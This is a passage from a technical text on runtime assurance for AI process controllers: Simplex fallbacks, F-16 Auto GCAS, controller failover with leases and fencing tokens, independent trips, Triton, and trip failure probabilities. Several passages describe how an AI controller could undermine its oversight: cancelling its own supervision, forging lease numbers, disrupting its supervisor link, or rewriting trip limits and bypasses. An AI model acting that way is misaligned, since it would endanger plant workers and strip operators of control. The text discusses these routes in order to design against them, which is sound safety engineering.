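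A switch is cruder than a filter but easier to verify. Its sudden changes can wear out actuators, whereas a filter's corrections are smooth. The filter needs a model of how every possible command changes h and must search for the best permitted command at each step. This takes a line of arithmetic for one valve, but for a unit with thirty valves it is a substantial computation that has to finish on time.

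Sometimes a filter has no permitted command to send. Suppose the vessel is at 111 °C and its metal is still hot from strong heating. The barrier condition allows a rise of 0.1 °C in the next minute, but the hot metal will raise the temperature by more than that even with the valve shut. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for such cases, so the vessel would still need the switch at 112 °C.

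Operators are also more likely to notice a switch to the fallback, which can trigger an alarm, than a filter's corrections. A filter might correct the AI every minute for weeks while the temperature on the screen stays smooth, and the operators may never realise that the AI keeps pushing towards the limit. The plant should therefore log the difference between the command the AI sent and the one the valve received, and raise an alarm if the difference persists.

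### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

The best field evidence in this literature comes from a fighter aircraft. In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for him to recover. At about the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

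Hobbs and colleagues treat Auto GCAS as a Simplex system in which the pilot takes the place of the unverified controller. The computer keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery, and compares that path with a terrain map. If the path comes within a set buffer of the terrain, the computer flies the recovery, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground. The F-16 version has only one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull-up. Engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre beforehand and pilots recognise it, though one calculated for each dive might sometimes be better.

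The developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. They did so because pilots might turn off a system that interfered, and it could then no longer protect them. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably be enough. To find out when pilots would feel a recovery was justified, researchers in a 1995 study had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they reached their own comfort threshold. From the results, the engineers decided that a recovery would not count as a nuisance if the system waited until less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would scrape the ground.

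In the 2016 incident, a fallback succeeded where human oversight had failed. The pilot was unconscious, and his supervisor could see the danger but couldn't move the controls. But one recovery can't show how often the system works. Hobbs and colleagues also mention a reliability of 98%, which increased test pilots' trust, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether the other 2% were missed dives or needless pull-ups. The ground is also an easy hazard to monitor because it stays still and people have mapped it, whereas a chemical process changes as its equipment ages and its raw materials vary.

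Two of the aircraft's rules would be dangerous if a plant copied them. First, the pilot can interrupt a recovery and switch the whole system off. This is reasonable for a trained human, but an AI with the same rights could cancel its own supervision. In a plant, these rights should belong to the operator. Second, Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if one of its supporting subsystems has failed, which leaves the pilot flying. If the vessel's monitor stopped intervening after a sensor failure, the AI would have sole control. The monitor should instead switch control of the valve to the fallback, or shut the valve if the fallback needs the same sensor.

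### Doing without a verified fallback

For the vessel, verifying the fallback is easy because it only has to shut off the steam. Verification is much harder for a group of aircraft that must all avoid one another. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need for this verification, so their fallback may be a neural network and may even be wrong.

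The AI proposes a command, and the fallback builds a plan that starts with it. The decision module simulates the whole plan. If the plan keeps the system safe indefinitely, the module stores it and carries out its first command. Otherwise, the module continues with the last plan that passed. If a controller crashes or a calculation takes too long, the stored plan still applies. On the vessel, a plan might be "follow the AI's command for 10 seconds, then shut the valve and leave it shut".

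Engineers still have to show that the decision module is correct and that its model of the process is accurate. They also need a safe plan to start with, which in the aircraft study was for every aircraft to fly in clockwise circles forever.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in simulation. In one study, robots crossed a circle to reach targets on the opposite side. The researchers deliberately weakened the robots' controllers by cutting their calculations short. With seven robots, the fallback produced a plan at step 11 in which two paths crossed. The decision module rejected it and used the stored plan, and the robots stayed apart. With twelve robots, the module rejected ten plans, but every robot still reached its target. The closest pair came within 1.724 units, just above the minimum allowed distance of 1.7.

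The aircraft study took neural networks meant to keep two aircraft apart and applied them to larger groups of simulated F-16s. The decision module required a separation of 1,500 feet.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Two aircraft collide | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both designs were safe, but the networks on their own sent the aircraft on wide detours. Black-Box Simplex let them fly much straighter, so the extra checking made the system less intrusive as well as safer.

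The half-foot margin in the fifteen-aircraft result is useful only if the model matches the aircraft exactly, which it would not in real wind. For the seven robots, the researchers also calculated the range of positions that sensor errors or disturbances could produce, which took only about 2 milliseconds. The same calculation may be much slower for a large chemical unit, and a wider range of possible outcomes means rejecting more of the AI's commands.

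### Wrong readings and wrong models

Even a correct monitor will make bad decisions if its thermometer is faulty. Jackson and colleagues point out that standard Simplex provides a safe counterpart for the controller, but not for the sensors or the software that interprets their readings. The safety case therefore depends on those working correctly.

Separate safeguards can all fail together if they share a sensor. Suppose the vessel's thermometer reads 10 °C too low. The monitor switches at a reading of 112 °C, when the vessel is actually at 122 °C. If the trip has its own thermometer, it has already shut off the steam. If it shares the faulty one and the switch also fails, the trip acts at a true temperature of 130 °C and the vessel peaks at 136 °C, only 4 °C below the temperature that damages it.

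A failure monitor can catch some of these faults by looking for missing signals, old readings and implausible values. It would catch a dead thermometer or one that reads 900 °C, but it might miss one stuck at 95 °C, which is a normal temperature for this vessel.

This problem is harder in self-driving cars. A good monitor should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary and catch most real dangers, but Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional car monitor cannot do all three. Telling a snowflake from an obstacle takes complex software, and a simpler monitor will either brake for snow or miss real dangers. They propose that the main controller should select sensor readings that support its action, and that the monitor should only check this evidence. The sensors would sign the readings so that the controller cannot fake them.

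The vessel's monitor has an easier task because a temperature is a single number. The difficulty returns when a plant uses a learned model to estimate something it does not measure directly, such as the concentration of a chemical. If the monitor relies on that estimate, the safety case also depends on the learned model. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues raise a similar problem in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda published in October 2026. They propose a Simplex layer for machines that use foundation models (large general-purpose AI models), but report no measurements of how well it would work. They also warn that sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions carry over into the structured descriptions of the world that later checks depend on.

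The model of the process can be wrong too. If the steam pressure is higher than the designers assumed, full steam might heat the vessel by 6 °C a minute instead of 4. The 30-second delay would add 3 °C, and a switch at 112 °C would lead to a peak of 121 °C, even if the residual heat is unchanged. The designers could allow for this by switching at 111 °C. Each such allowance shrinks the recoverable region, so the AI loses control earlier.

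### Returning control to the AI

If the switch gives control back as soon as the temperature drops below 112 °C, an AI that commanded full steam before will probably do so again. The vessel returns to 112 °C, the fallback takes over, and the delay and residual heat carry the temperature up to 120 °C again. This cycle could continue all night, wearing out the valve and repeatedly bringing the vessel to its trip point.

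A gap between the two thresholds slows the cycle of switching back and forth. For example, the fallback could take over at 112 °C and return control only at 95 °C. Engineers call this hysteresis, and household thermostats use it too. The switch can also latch, so that the fallback keeps control until a separate release condition is met. Hobbs and colleagues list several possible conditions, including a fixed time, a particular system state, and a human operator's decision after assessing the problem.

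Existing designs differ in when they return control. Auto GCAS keeps control only until the aircraft is clear of the ground. Black-Box Simplex returns control to the AI, without human involvement, as soon as the AI's command leads to a plan that passes the check. This suits a robot whose controller occasionally makes a poor choice, but it suits an unattended plant much less well because the AI could lose and regain control fifty times in a night without anyone knowing.

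For the vessel, the AI should lose authority automatically but regain it only after an operator has found out why the switch acted. A plant that finds this too disruptive could allow one automatic return and require an operator after the switch acts a second time. In either case, no AI controller should be able to write to the reset.

The fallback must then be able to run the vessel for hours as well as handle the emergency. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which only deal with an emergency, from reversionary controllers, which also continue the rest of the job. If the vessel's fallback can only shut the valve, every intervention stops production until someone arrives, and the operators will be under pressure to put the AI back in control quickly. An ordinary PID controller that can hold the vessel at 90 °C avoids this.

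### Fallbacks that are safe alone but not together

Facilities with several AI controllers will probably have several fallbacks, but giving each controller its own switch isn't enough. Phan and colleagues show why with a simulated rover that visits targets and has to recharge along the way. A planning controller picks the next target, and a navigation controller steers. When the battery runs low, the planner's fallback sends the rover back to the last charging station. But the ordinary navigation controller does not guarantee how much energy the return will take.

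The solution is to give each component a contract that states what it assumes and what it guarantees. The navigation fallback guarantees that retracing the rover's path uses at most the energy of the outward journey plus a fixed allowance for error. The planner can use this limit to calculate when to turn back. It has to keep enough energy for the return, for turning round, and for any distance the rover covers before the next check. A direct signal between the two decision modules makes navigation switch to its fallback whenever the planner does.

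In the simulation, the rover turned back with 29.07 units of battery out of 100 and reached the charging station with 0.07 left. The calculation left almost no charge unused, but the simulation assumed no errors in movement or position. A real rover with slipping wheels would need more in reserve.

Contracts also let engineers check each component against what its neighbours guarantee, instead of analysing every combination of controllers that could be in charge. With n pairs of main and fallback controllers, there are 2ⁿ such combinations, or 1,024 for ten pairs.

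The same problem can occur with steam. Suppose a second, identical vessel is on the same steam line. The first vessel's fallback shuts its valve, which is safe for that vessel but raises the pressure in the line. The second vessel then heats by 6 °C a minute instead of 4, and its switch at 112 °C comes too late to prevent a trip, even though each fallback worked as designed. A contract would set the highest steam pressure that the second vessel's designers may assume, and the first vessel's fallback would have to close its valve slowly enough to keep the pressure within that limit.

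Fallbacks can also send conflicting commands to the same equipment. When an aircraft is near the ground and close to a forbidden area, one fallback may command a climb and another a turn. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most critical danger first, even if the aircraft enters the forbidden area as a result. An integrated design can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it costs much more and takes longer to develop.

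### GURU and a hierarchy of agents

In *GURU* (November 2026), Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues apply the Simplex pattern to a whole hierarchy of AI agents. GURU is a system for engineering and operations work from MSBAI, a Los Angeles company. MSBAI staff wrote the paper, so it is a developer's account of its own product.

Planning agents set out the work, action agents turn plans into specific decisions, and navigation agents carry out those decisions in software or equipment. Learned models may propose and rank actions at any level. A rules engine then checks every consequential action and its predicted effect against hard limits. It can block the action, lower its ranking, start a fallback or refer the matter to a person, depending on the severity of the violation. Validated physics software or an established algorithm, not a learned model, makes the final decision on whether an action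 is acceptable.

The most relevant measurement comes from aircraft simulation. To simulate the airflow around an aircraft, engineers first divide the surrounding space into a grid, which should capture the thin layer of air next to the surface. On 312 aircraft surfaces, the complete system scored 98% on this measure, and turning off the symbolic rules reduced the score to 85%. Turning off two of the learned components reduced it more, by 23 and 18 points. These figures come from the group's earlier peer-reviewed work, which used a grid generator that GURU has since replaced. The experiment shows that the rules improve grid quality, but it did not measure how often they stop a dangerous command.

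The full workflow also raised the share of simulations that reached a stable solution from under 1% to 74% across 100 aircraft shapes that were new to it. However, a failed simulation wastes computer time and harms nobody.

There is less evidence for physical control. GURU has coordinated teams of 200 aircraft, but only in simulation. For a small nuclear reactor, the rules engine would reject any command to the control drums, which regulate the reaction, if the predicted reactivity or fuel temperature exceeded its limit. Grosvenor and colleagues present this as part of the design, not a test result, and say that several of the reactor control mechanisms remain research targets. The reactor also needs more than a veto, because blocking a command to a control drum leaves the drum where it is while the reactor keeps running, whereas a blocked simulation job can wait.

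## What happens when a standby controller takes over

In a Simplex design, the fallback replaces an AI controller that is still running but sending unsafe commands. Controllers also crash, lose power or drop off the network, and another device then has to command the valve. Plants have long dealt with this by installing a second controller. In a plant with several AI controllers, the takeover rules determine which one takes control, including at night, when the control room may be unstaffed.

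### From missed signals to a new controller

Much of the recent research comes from Bjarne Johansson of the automation company ABB and his colleagues at Mälardalen University in Sweden. Johansson (2025), in a doctoral thesis, describes the usual arrangement, standby redundancy. A primary controller commands the equipment while a standby waits to replace it, because an unplanned stop can be very costly. A takeover goes like this:

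1. The primary sends the standby a short signal, called a heartbeat, at a fixed interval. It also sends copies of its latest internal state.
2. The standby counts the heartbeats that fail to arrive.
3. When the count passes a set limit, the standby declares the primary failed.
4. The standby loads the last state it received and begins to command the actuators.

With a low limit, a brief network disturbance can trigger a needless takeover. With a high one, the process goes longer without a controller.

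Standbys differ in how ready they are. A cold standby is a spare unit in storage with its power off. A warm standby is running and can take over, but does not carry out all of the primary's work. A hot standby does the same calculations as the primary but does not output the results.

The copied state prevents a jump in the output. If a PID controller is holding the invented vessel steady at 90 °C with its valve at 40%, the error is zero and constant. The proportional and derivative terms are therefore both zero, and the integral term, the sum of past errors, supplies the full 40%. A standby that started with its integral at zero would command 0%, and the vessel would cool by about 2.7 °C a minute. With the primary's integral, it commands 40% and the valve doesn't move. Engineers call this bumpless transfer.

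A PID fallback that takes over from a neural network has no matching state to copy, but it can set its integral term so that its first command equals the valve's current position.

Heartbeats only show whether a controller has gone silent. Johansson's thesis generally assumes that a failed controller stops sending output, but an AI that commands full steam for no good reason may still send every heartbeat on time. The run-time monitor has to catch such commands. The control program itself should send the heartbeat at the end of each calculation, because a separate program on the same computer could keep sending it after the controller had frozen.

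### Two controllers in charge at once

When heartbeats stop, either the primary has failed or the link between the two controllers has broken. The standby cannot distinguish these cases because it receives nothing in either one. If it takes over when only the link has broken, the primary is still working, and both controllers command the same equipment. Engineers call this a dual primary, or split brain.

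In *Consistency Before Availability*, Johansson, Rågberger and colleagues produced the fault on a test bench. Two controllers, joined by two separate networks, received a smooth wave of input values and passed it to a receiver that stood in for an actuator. The researchers then broke both networks so that only one controller still got the input. The other substituted a preset value of zero, as its program required. The receiver got both the wave and the zeros, so its output was badly distorted.

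A preset input could do more harm on the vessel. If a standby controller that was cut off substituted 0 °C for the missing temperature, it would command full steam.

Manufacturers handle this in two ways, and neither is fully satisfactory. Some systems switch off redundancy as soon as one of the two links fails, which leaves no replacement if the primary fails before the link is repaired. Others keep it on, so losing the second link produces two primaries. The CAP theorem, a result in computer science, shows that this choice is unavoidable because a system cannot stay both consistent and available while its network is split. Johansson and Rågberger's group argues that it is "better to have no output than conflicting outputs", since output modules can go to a preset value when commands stop.

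### Voting and a third reference point

A majority vote settles which controller is in charge if there are at least three voters. When the network splits, at most one side can contain a majority, and only that side may appoint a primary. But plants usually install controllers in pairs, and if the two lose contact, neither has a majority.

Johansson and colleagues use one of the network switches that already connect the equipment as a third vote. When the primary's heartbeats stop, the standby tests whether it can reach this reference switch, and takes over only if it can. A primary that loses contact with the switch tries to agree on another with the standby. If they can't agree, the primary gives up control. The switch must not share a power supply with either controller, or one fault could disable the switch and that controller together.

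The bench tests compared this method with heartbeats alone. In each test, one of the two networks was already down.

| Second fault | Heartbeats alone | With a reference switch |
|---|---|---|
| Break between the standby and the reference switch | Two primaries, badly distorted output | The primary stays in charge, correct output |
| Break between the primary and the reference switch | Two primaries, slightly distorted output | The standby takes over and the primary withdraws, correct output |
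| Failure of the reference switch | Two primaries, badly distorted output | No primary, and the receiver keeps the last value |

They also calculated the odds of each failure over ten years. With three switches on each network, heartbeats alone gave a 0.025% chance of having two primaries, while the new method gave about a 0.0085% chance of having no primary. With one switch on each network, the two chances were almost equal, at about 0.003%. The calculation allows a week for the first repair and treats failures as independent, so it leaves out failures with a shared cause, such as a digger cutting both cables or a faulty update to every switch. These may well be more likely than two unrelated breakdowns in a week.

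The method had a flaw that these tests missed. Johansson, Pourvatan and colleagues examined the method in *Formal Verification of Consistency for Systems with Redundant Controllers* (2024), using a model checker, which explores every sequence of events in a simplified model. Three of the eight cases ended with two primaries. In one, any device could fail at any event. In another, a switch on each network failed at the same moment. In the third, a passing disturbance caused heartbeats to go missing.

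One cause was that the standby skipped the test of the reference switch if heartbeats stopped on both networks at once, on the assumption that the primary had failed. Requiring the test every time wasn't enough, because the heartbeats and the test are separate messages. A disturbance can block the heartbeats and then clear in time for the test to succeed, while the primary is still in control.

Rebeca's *Consistency of Distributed Controllers* summarises later timing analysis, which found that the method avoids having two primaries if the network failures are far enough apart in time. The minimum gap depends on the heartbeat period and the network delay. This is reassuring for unrelated failures, but much less so for a power cut, which can cause several failures at once.

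### Authority that expires

Johansson and Pourvatan's group fixed the flaw with a lease. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the technique to keep copies of files consistent across a computer network, and defined a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights for a limited period. If the holder becomes unreachable, the others wait for the lease to run out.

This suits a controller cut off by a broken link, because it stops when time runs out on its own clock, without needing to receive a message. In the repaired method, the reference switch records when the primary last checked in, and the standby checks that time before taking over. The model checker explored 15,891 states of this version without finding two primaries at once. However, every device in the model has the same clock, so the result doesn't cover clocks that disagree.

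Gray and Cheriton had allowed for that. The holder must count its lease as shorter than the term granted, by the time the message took to arrive plus an allowance for clock error. Trencséni (2026), in *PaxosLease Revisited*, gives a rule for clocks that run at slightly different speeds. If the holder's authority lasts D and each clock may run fast or slow by a fraction ρ, the others must wait at least

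D · (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

Suppose the vessel's primary controller renews its authority every 100 ms, and each renewal lasts 500 ms. With clocks accurate to 1%, the standby has to wait 500 × 1.01 / 0.99, or about 510 ms, before taking over, to allow for clock error. These figures are illustrative, and ordinary quartz clocks are far more accurate. The primary can lose three renewals in a row and keep control if the fourth gets through.

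During those 510 ms no controller commands the valve, which stays in its last position. Even if the valve was fully open, the vessel warms by only 4 × 0.51 / 60 = 0.034 °C. The AI sends a command every 10 seconds, so most takeovers would fall between two commands.

The device that grants leases must be reliable too. If it restarts and forgets an existing lease, it could grant a second one too early, so it has to refuse all requests until any old lease is certain to have expired. Trencséni studied a protocol from 2012 in which several devices grant a lease by majority, and found with a model checker that, under the original rules, renewing a lease after one of these devices had restarted could produce two holders. Two open-source databases had used the protocol, and their code had other bugs. A plant is better off with a formally checked protocol than with one its engineers wrote themselves.

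For safety-critical plants, *Towards high-integrity redundancy role leasing*, by Johansson, Holmgren and colleagues, proposes putting the lease-granting function in a network switch with two different processors that must agree before it grants a lease. Each processor has its own clock, since a single fast clock could end a lease too soon. If the processors disagree, the switch sends no answer. This is a design, not a tested product. It treats having no primary controller as safe and having two as dangerous, which is reasonable for the vessel but not for every process.

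### Processes that cannot wait half a second

Johansson and Pourvatan's group cite 500 ms as the longest tolerable takeover in process control. The vessel's 510 ms is slightly longer, but the vessel can tolerate it because it heats slowly. A compressor whose shaft floats on magnetic bearings needs a faster takeover because the shaft needs corrections thousands of times a second. Some fighter aircraft are unstable by design and could go out of control in about a second without their flight computers.

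More frequent heartbeats help up to a point. With a heartbeat every 5 ms and a limit of two misses, the Swedish test bench showed no visible gap when the primary failed. But a shorter lease also lets a shorter network disturbance remove a healthy controller.

Aircraft often avoid the takeover by running three computers at once. A voter passes on the output that at least two agree on, so losing one leaves no gap. This protects against a broken computer, though three copies of the same program can all make the same mistake. For the compressor, engineers can keep the fast loop in a small dedicated controller and let the AI adjust only slower targets, so the shaft stays in position if the AI drops out for half a second. They can also fit mechanical bearings to catch the shaft if the magnets fail.

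### Blocking commands from a controller that has been replaced

A lease works only if its holder stops acting when the lease expires, but a paused program can't check the time. Kleppmann (2016) points out that a program can pause for longer than its lease lasts, occasionally for minutes, and then carry on with what it was about to do. Checking the lease just before acting doesn't solve this, because the pause can come after the check.

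Suppose the primary AI checks its lease with 50 ms left, freezes for 40 seconds, and then sends "open to 100%". The standby has been in charge for most of that time. The valve would open fully and stay open until the standby's next command, up to 10 seconds later.

Numbered commands prevent this. Every new lease comes with a higher number, which the controller attaches to its commands. The receiver stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any command with a lower one. If the old primary holds number 7 and the standby holds number 8, the receiver discards the old primary's late command once it has accepted one from the standby. The notes for etcd, a widely used program for coordinating computers, recommend this check because leases depend on physical clocks. The arbiter beside an ordinary valve can do the check, since the valve can't compare numbers itself.

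The standby should send a command as soon as it takes over, because the arbiter accepts the old controller's number, 7, until it has seen an 8. Every route to the valve also needs to check the number. Codemia's *Split Brain and Fencing Tokens*, a tutorial and therefore weak evidence, describes a job scheduler that froze for 40 seconds and was correctly replaced by a standby. But the machines that carried out the jobs accepted requests without checking any number, so electing the standby was not enough to protect them.

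Fencing by force cuts the old primary off from the equipment by switching off its power or opening a relay on its output. It works with simple valves, but the signal to the relay must not travel over the link that has just failed. If each controller can cut off the other, both may do so when the link between them breaks. A changeover relay prevents this because it always connects exactly one of them.

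Numbers guard against accidents, but an AI that could write its own number, or an intruder on its computer, could choose 9. The arbiter should therefore get the current number directly from the device that grants leases and require proof of which controller sent each command. *AI-Paging* (2026), a design for AI services on telecom networks, goes further and removes a service's traffic-routing rules when its lease expires ("no lease, no steering"). This makes expiry easy to test. On the vessel, an engineer could let the lease lapse, send a command from the AI's account and confirm that the valve doesn't move.

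### Losing the supervising controller or the operators

In the cases so far, the standby takes over the failed controller's job. The situation is different when the subordinate AI loses contact with the supervising AI, or the whole vessel loses contact with the control room, because the subordinate was never meant to do the missing party's job. There are four possible responses.

| Response | What happens on the vessel (illustrative) | When it is defensible |
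|---|---|---|
| Hold the last output | At 40% the temperature stays level if nothing else changes. At 100% the vessel reaches the trip in 7.5 minutes. | For seconds, on a slow process |
| Pass control to the fallback | The PID controller holds the last approved target. | For hours, if operators can still watch and intervene |
| Go to a safe state | The steam valve shuts. The vessel warms by up to 6 °C, then cools. | When stopping is harmless, or no human can intervene |
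| Carry on alone | The subordinate AI keeps to its last target and limits. | For a short, fixed time, with the limits enforced elsewhere and operators still in contact |

Holding the output can be unsafe, because a valve left at 40% can overheat the vessel if the inflow of cold material drops. Switching to a safe state can also be the wrong choice. Shutting off steam is usually harmless, but shutting off ventilation in a tunnel or cooling water to a reactor is not, so these processes need a fallback that can run for a long time without help.

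Plants can combine the responses in stages. In *Occamy* (2026), a design for data-centre networks, nodes that lose contact with the central controller keep the last schedule they received. If the loss persists, they may switch together to a simple fixed rotation. On the vessel, the valve could hold its position for 10 seconds before the fallback takes over at the last approved target.

A standby controller that takes over should never have more authority than the controller it replaces. Suppose the supervising AI may choose a target between 85 and 95 °C but cannot move the valve, while the subordinate AI may open the valve to 60% but cannot choose the target. If the subordinate takes on the supervisor's role and keeps its own, it controls both the target and the valve, which neither AI did before. Nobody has assessed that combination, and it would take effect just when the subordinate has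 lost one of its checks. It is safer to freeze the target until the supervisor or an operator returns. If the plant needs new targets before then, a separate standby for the supervising AI can choose them within the same range.

Reducing the subordinate's authority when it loses contact with its supervisor also improves security, because it removes an incentive to break the link. If losing contact gave the subordinate more freedom, anyone who wanted it to have that freedom would only have to cut a cable. If an AI scored better without its supervisor and could disrupt the link, for example by flooding it with messages, optimisation would reward it for doing so.

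A plant should treat the loss of human contact as a separate fault, with its own detector and alarm, because the controllers can keep exchanging heartbeats while the link to the control room is down. The link can also fail in one direction, so that readings still arrive but commands do not. A test signal should therefore travel from the vessel to the operator's screen and back along the path that a stop command would take. The screen should show the age of each reading and blank any reading that is too old. The alarm needs a separate route, such as a horn on site or a telephone line.

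A working link shows only that the operator's computer is on. The system can detect that the operator is absent only if it requires a person to do something, such as renew the AI's authority at intervals.

In the worst case, full steam starts with the vessel at 90 °C just as the link fails, and the trip fails too. Based on the vessel's figures, someone would then have to cut the steam within 11 minutes to prevent damage. If an operator needs 5 minutes to act once contact returns, the outage can last no more than 6 minutes. A simple timer outside the AI controllers should therefore shut off the steam after 6 minutes without contact, unless someone has reached the local panel.

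When the missing controller comes back, it shouldn't resume command by itself. In Johansson and Rågberger's method, a restarted controller becomes the standby if it detects a working primary. Otherwise, it waits until an engineer confirms that it may take charge. The engineer must first make sure that no other primary is running on the far side of a broken network.

### Testing the rules with deliberate faults

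Takeover rules are idle almost all the time, so a mistake in them can go unnoticed for years. Fault injection means causing the failures deliberately, on a test system or during a planned shutdown. For the vessel, the tests might include these:

| Injected fault | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Stop the primary | The standby takes over about 510 ms after the last renewal, and the valve does not jump. |
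| Freeze the primary for 40 seconds, then release it | The arbiter refuses its late command. |
| Block heartbeats for two seconds, then restore them | Never more than one controller can move the valve. |
| Run one of the lease-granting device's two clocks 5% fast | The clocks disagree, and the device grants nothing. |
| Disconnect the supervising AI | The target stays put, and the subordinate AI gains no permissions. |
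| Block commands from the control room but let readings through | The alarm for lost human contact sounds, and the steam shuts after 6 minutes. |

The clock test matters because the error is so small. If the device had only the fast clock, it would count 510 ms in about 486 ms and could appoint a second controller 14 ms before the first had to stop.

Short disturbances and delays deserve as many tests as lasting breaks, because the Swedish bench tests used only lasting breaks and missed the flaw that the model checker found. In *Actors for Timing Analysis of Distributed Redundant Controllers*, Sirjani, Lee and colleagues describe a way to test these cases by running real controllers with simulated network switches that can fail, lose messages or deliver them late. They also calculate the longest delay the system can tolerate before it becomes inconsistent.

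Engineers should take the results from the arbiter at the valve, because only the arbiter records both controllers' commands during a split. Each controller's own log may show a normal period in charge.

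## Protection systems that no controller can switch off

The arbiter, the run-time monitor and the fallback controller all act through the same steam valve. If that valve sticks open, none of them can stop the heating. A protection system has its own equipment, from the sensor to the valve.

### How a trip works

On the invented vessel, the trip at 120 °C works like this:

1. A second thermometer, in its own pocket in the vessel wall, measures the temperature. No controller uses it.
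2. A simple logic unit compares the reading with 120 °C. The unit can be a relay, or a small computer built for safety work that runs a few lines of fixed logic.
3. Below the limit, the unit supplies current to an electromagnet. This holds open a second steam valve, upstream of the one that the AI moves.
4. At 120 °C the unit cuts the current, and a spring closes the second valve. The AI's valve can stay wide open, because no steam reaches it.
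5. The second valve stays shut after the vessel cools, until an operator resets the trip by hand at the panel.

A broken wire, a blown fuse or a power cut also stops the current, so these faults shut off the steam instead of disabling the trip. Engineers call this "de-energise to trip". The NRC's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, the American nuclear regulator's basic design rules, include the same principle as Criterion 23. A protection system that loses power or compressed air, or is exposed to fire or steam, must fail into a safe state or another state that its designers have shown to be acceptable. The second option is useful for equipment such as a cooling pump, which may have to keep running.

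Some faults stay hidden even in this design. For example, a valve with a rusted stem appears to work until a test or an emergency requires it to close.

### Separation from the controllers

IEC 61511, the international standard for protection systems in the process industries, requires the ordinary control system to be separate and independent enough that it cannot compromise the protection system. A control system that itself meets the safety standard is exempt, but it would be very hard to show that a neural network does.

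The standard also restricts shared devices. If the AI and the trip share a thermometer and it sticks at 85 °C, the AI keeps adding steam to reach its 90 °C target. The same false reading keeps the trip from activating when the real temperature becomes dangerous.

Criterion 24 of the nuclear rules covers components that control and protection share. If one fails or someone takes it out of service, the remaining equipment must still meet every requirement for reliability, redundancy and independence. The two systems can therefore share a sensor only if the protection system has enough others to work without it. Criterion 25 adds that the protection system must cope with any single malfunction of the reactor's power control, such as accidental withdrawal of the control rods. For the vessel, the equivalent malfunction is an AI holding its valve fully open.

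In its guidance for research reactors and similar facilities, the NRC accepts that most of them can pose an acceptably small risk to the public without separation, though high-power test reactors may need it. A plant owner could make a similar case for omitting separation on a tank of warm water, but not on a vessel that could injure people.

As with a gate, separate hardware isn't enough if a controller can still change the settings. The table shows what could happen if the subordinate AI had write access to the vessel's trip.

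| What the AI could change (illustrative) | Result |
|---|---|
| The trip limit, from 120 to 150 °C | The trip still works, but the vessel is damaged at 140 °C. |
| The thermometer's range setting | A true 120 °C could appear as 100 °C. |
| The bypass | The trip stops responding to the temperature. |
| The reset | The AI could restore the steam after every trip. |
| The logic program | Any of the above, and a false "healthy" signal on the screen. |

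A reliability calculation would miss all five, because no component has broken. Training could also favour such changes, since trips cost production.

The safest link therefore carries readings out of the protection system and nothing in. One reasonable exception is a wire that lets an AI request a trip but can never cancel or delay one.

### The Triton intrusion

In 2017, intruders used malicious software now known as Triton to load their own code onto the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They went through the plant's networks to reach an engineering computer that could program the controllers. The controllers had a physical key switch meant to block changes to their code during normal operation, but staff had left it in the position that allows reprogramming. In August the controllers detected an internal fault and shut down part of the plant. Investigators looking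 for the cause found the intrusion.

The plant had separate safety controllers, as the standards recommend, but one computer connected them to networks that the intruders could reach. The fail-safe design limited the harm and exposed the attack. This was partly luck, because better-written code might have stayed hidden until a real emergency.

A plant can reduce this risk by raising an alarm whenever the key leaves the "run" position and keeping the programming computer disconnected between planned changes. It should also keep AI agents off that computer, because a language-model agent with a login there would have the access that the intruders had to break in to get.

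### How often a trip fails when needed

The usual measure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the protection system does not work at the moment the process needs it. Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until a test, and let T be the time between tests. If the channel worked at the last test, the probability that it has failed t hours later is about λt. The average over the whole interval is

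(1/T) · ∫λt dt = λT/2

A channel here means a complete set of thermometer, logic and valve. Suppose λ is 10⁻⁶ an hour, or one dangerous failure in about 114 years, and engineers test the channel once a year, every 8,760 hours. Then

10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0044

so the trip fails about once in 230 demands.

Now add a second complete channel, and let either one shut off the steam. If the channels fail independently, the chance that both have failed by time t is (λt)², and the average is

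λ²T²/3 = 0.00876² / 3 = 2.6 × 10⁻⁵

This is a little worse than 0.0044 squared, because both channels are most likely to have failed at the same time of year, just before the test.

The independence assumption is the weak point. Some failures disable both channels for one shared reason, such as a batch of faulty valves or a technician who sets both thermometers wrongly. The standard way to include these common-cause failures is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed share β of each channel's failures hits every channel at once. With β at 5%, the calculation has two parts:

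- Common-cause failures: 0.05 × 0.00876 / 2 = 2.19 × 10⁻⁴
- Independent failures: (0.95 × 0.00876)² / 3 = 0.23 × 10⁻⁴

The total is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, more than nine times the figure for independent channels. Multiplying by the number of demands per year gives the expected number of failed trips per year. The table assumes one demand every two years.

| Design (illustrative) | Probability of failure on demand | Failed trips a year | One failed trip in about |
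|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0044 | 0.0022 | 460 years |
| Two channels, independent | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 78,000 years |
| Two channels, 5% common cause | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 8,300 years |

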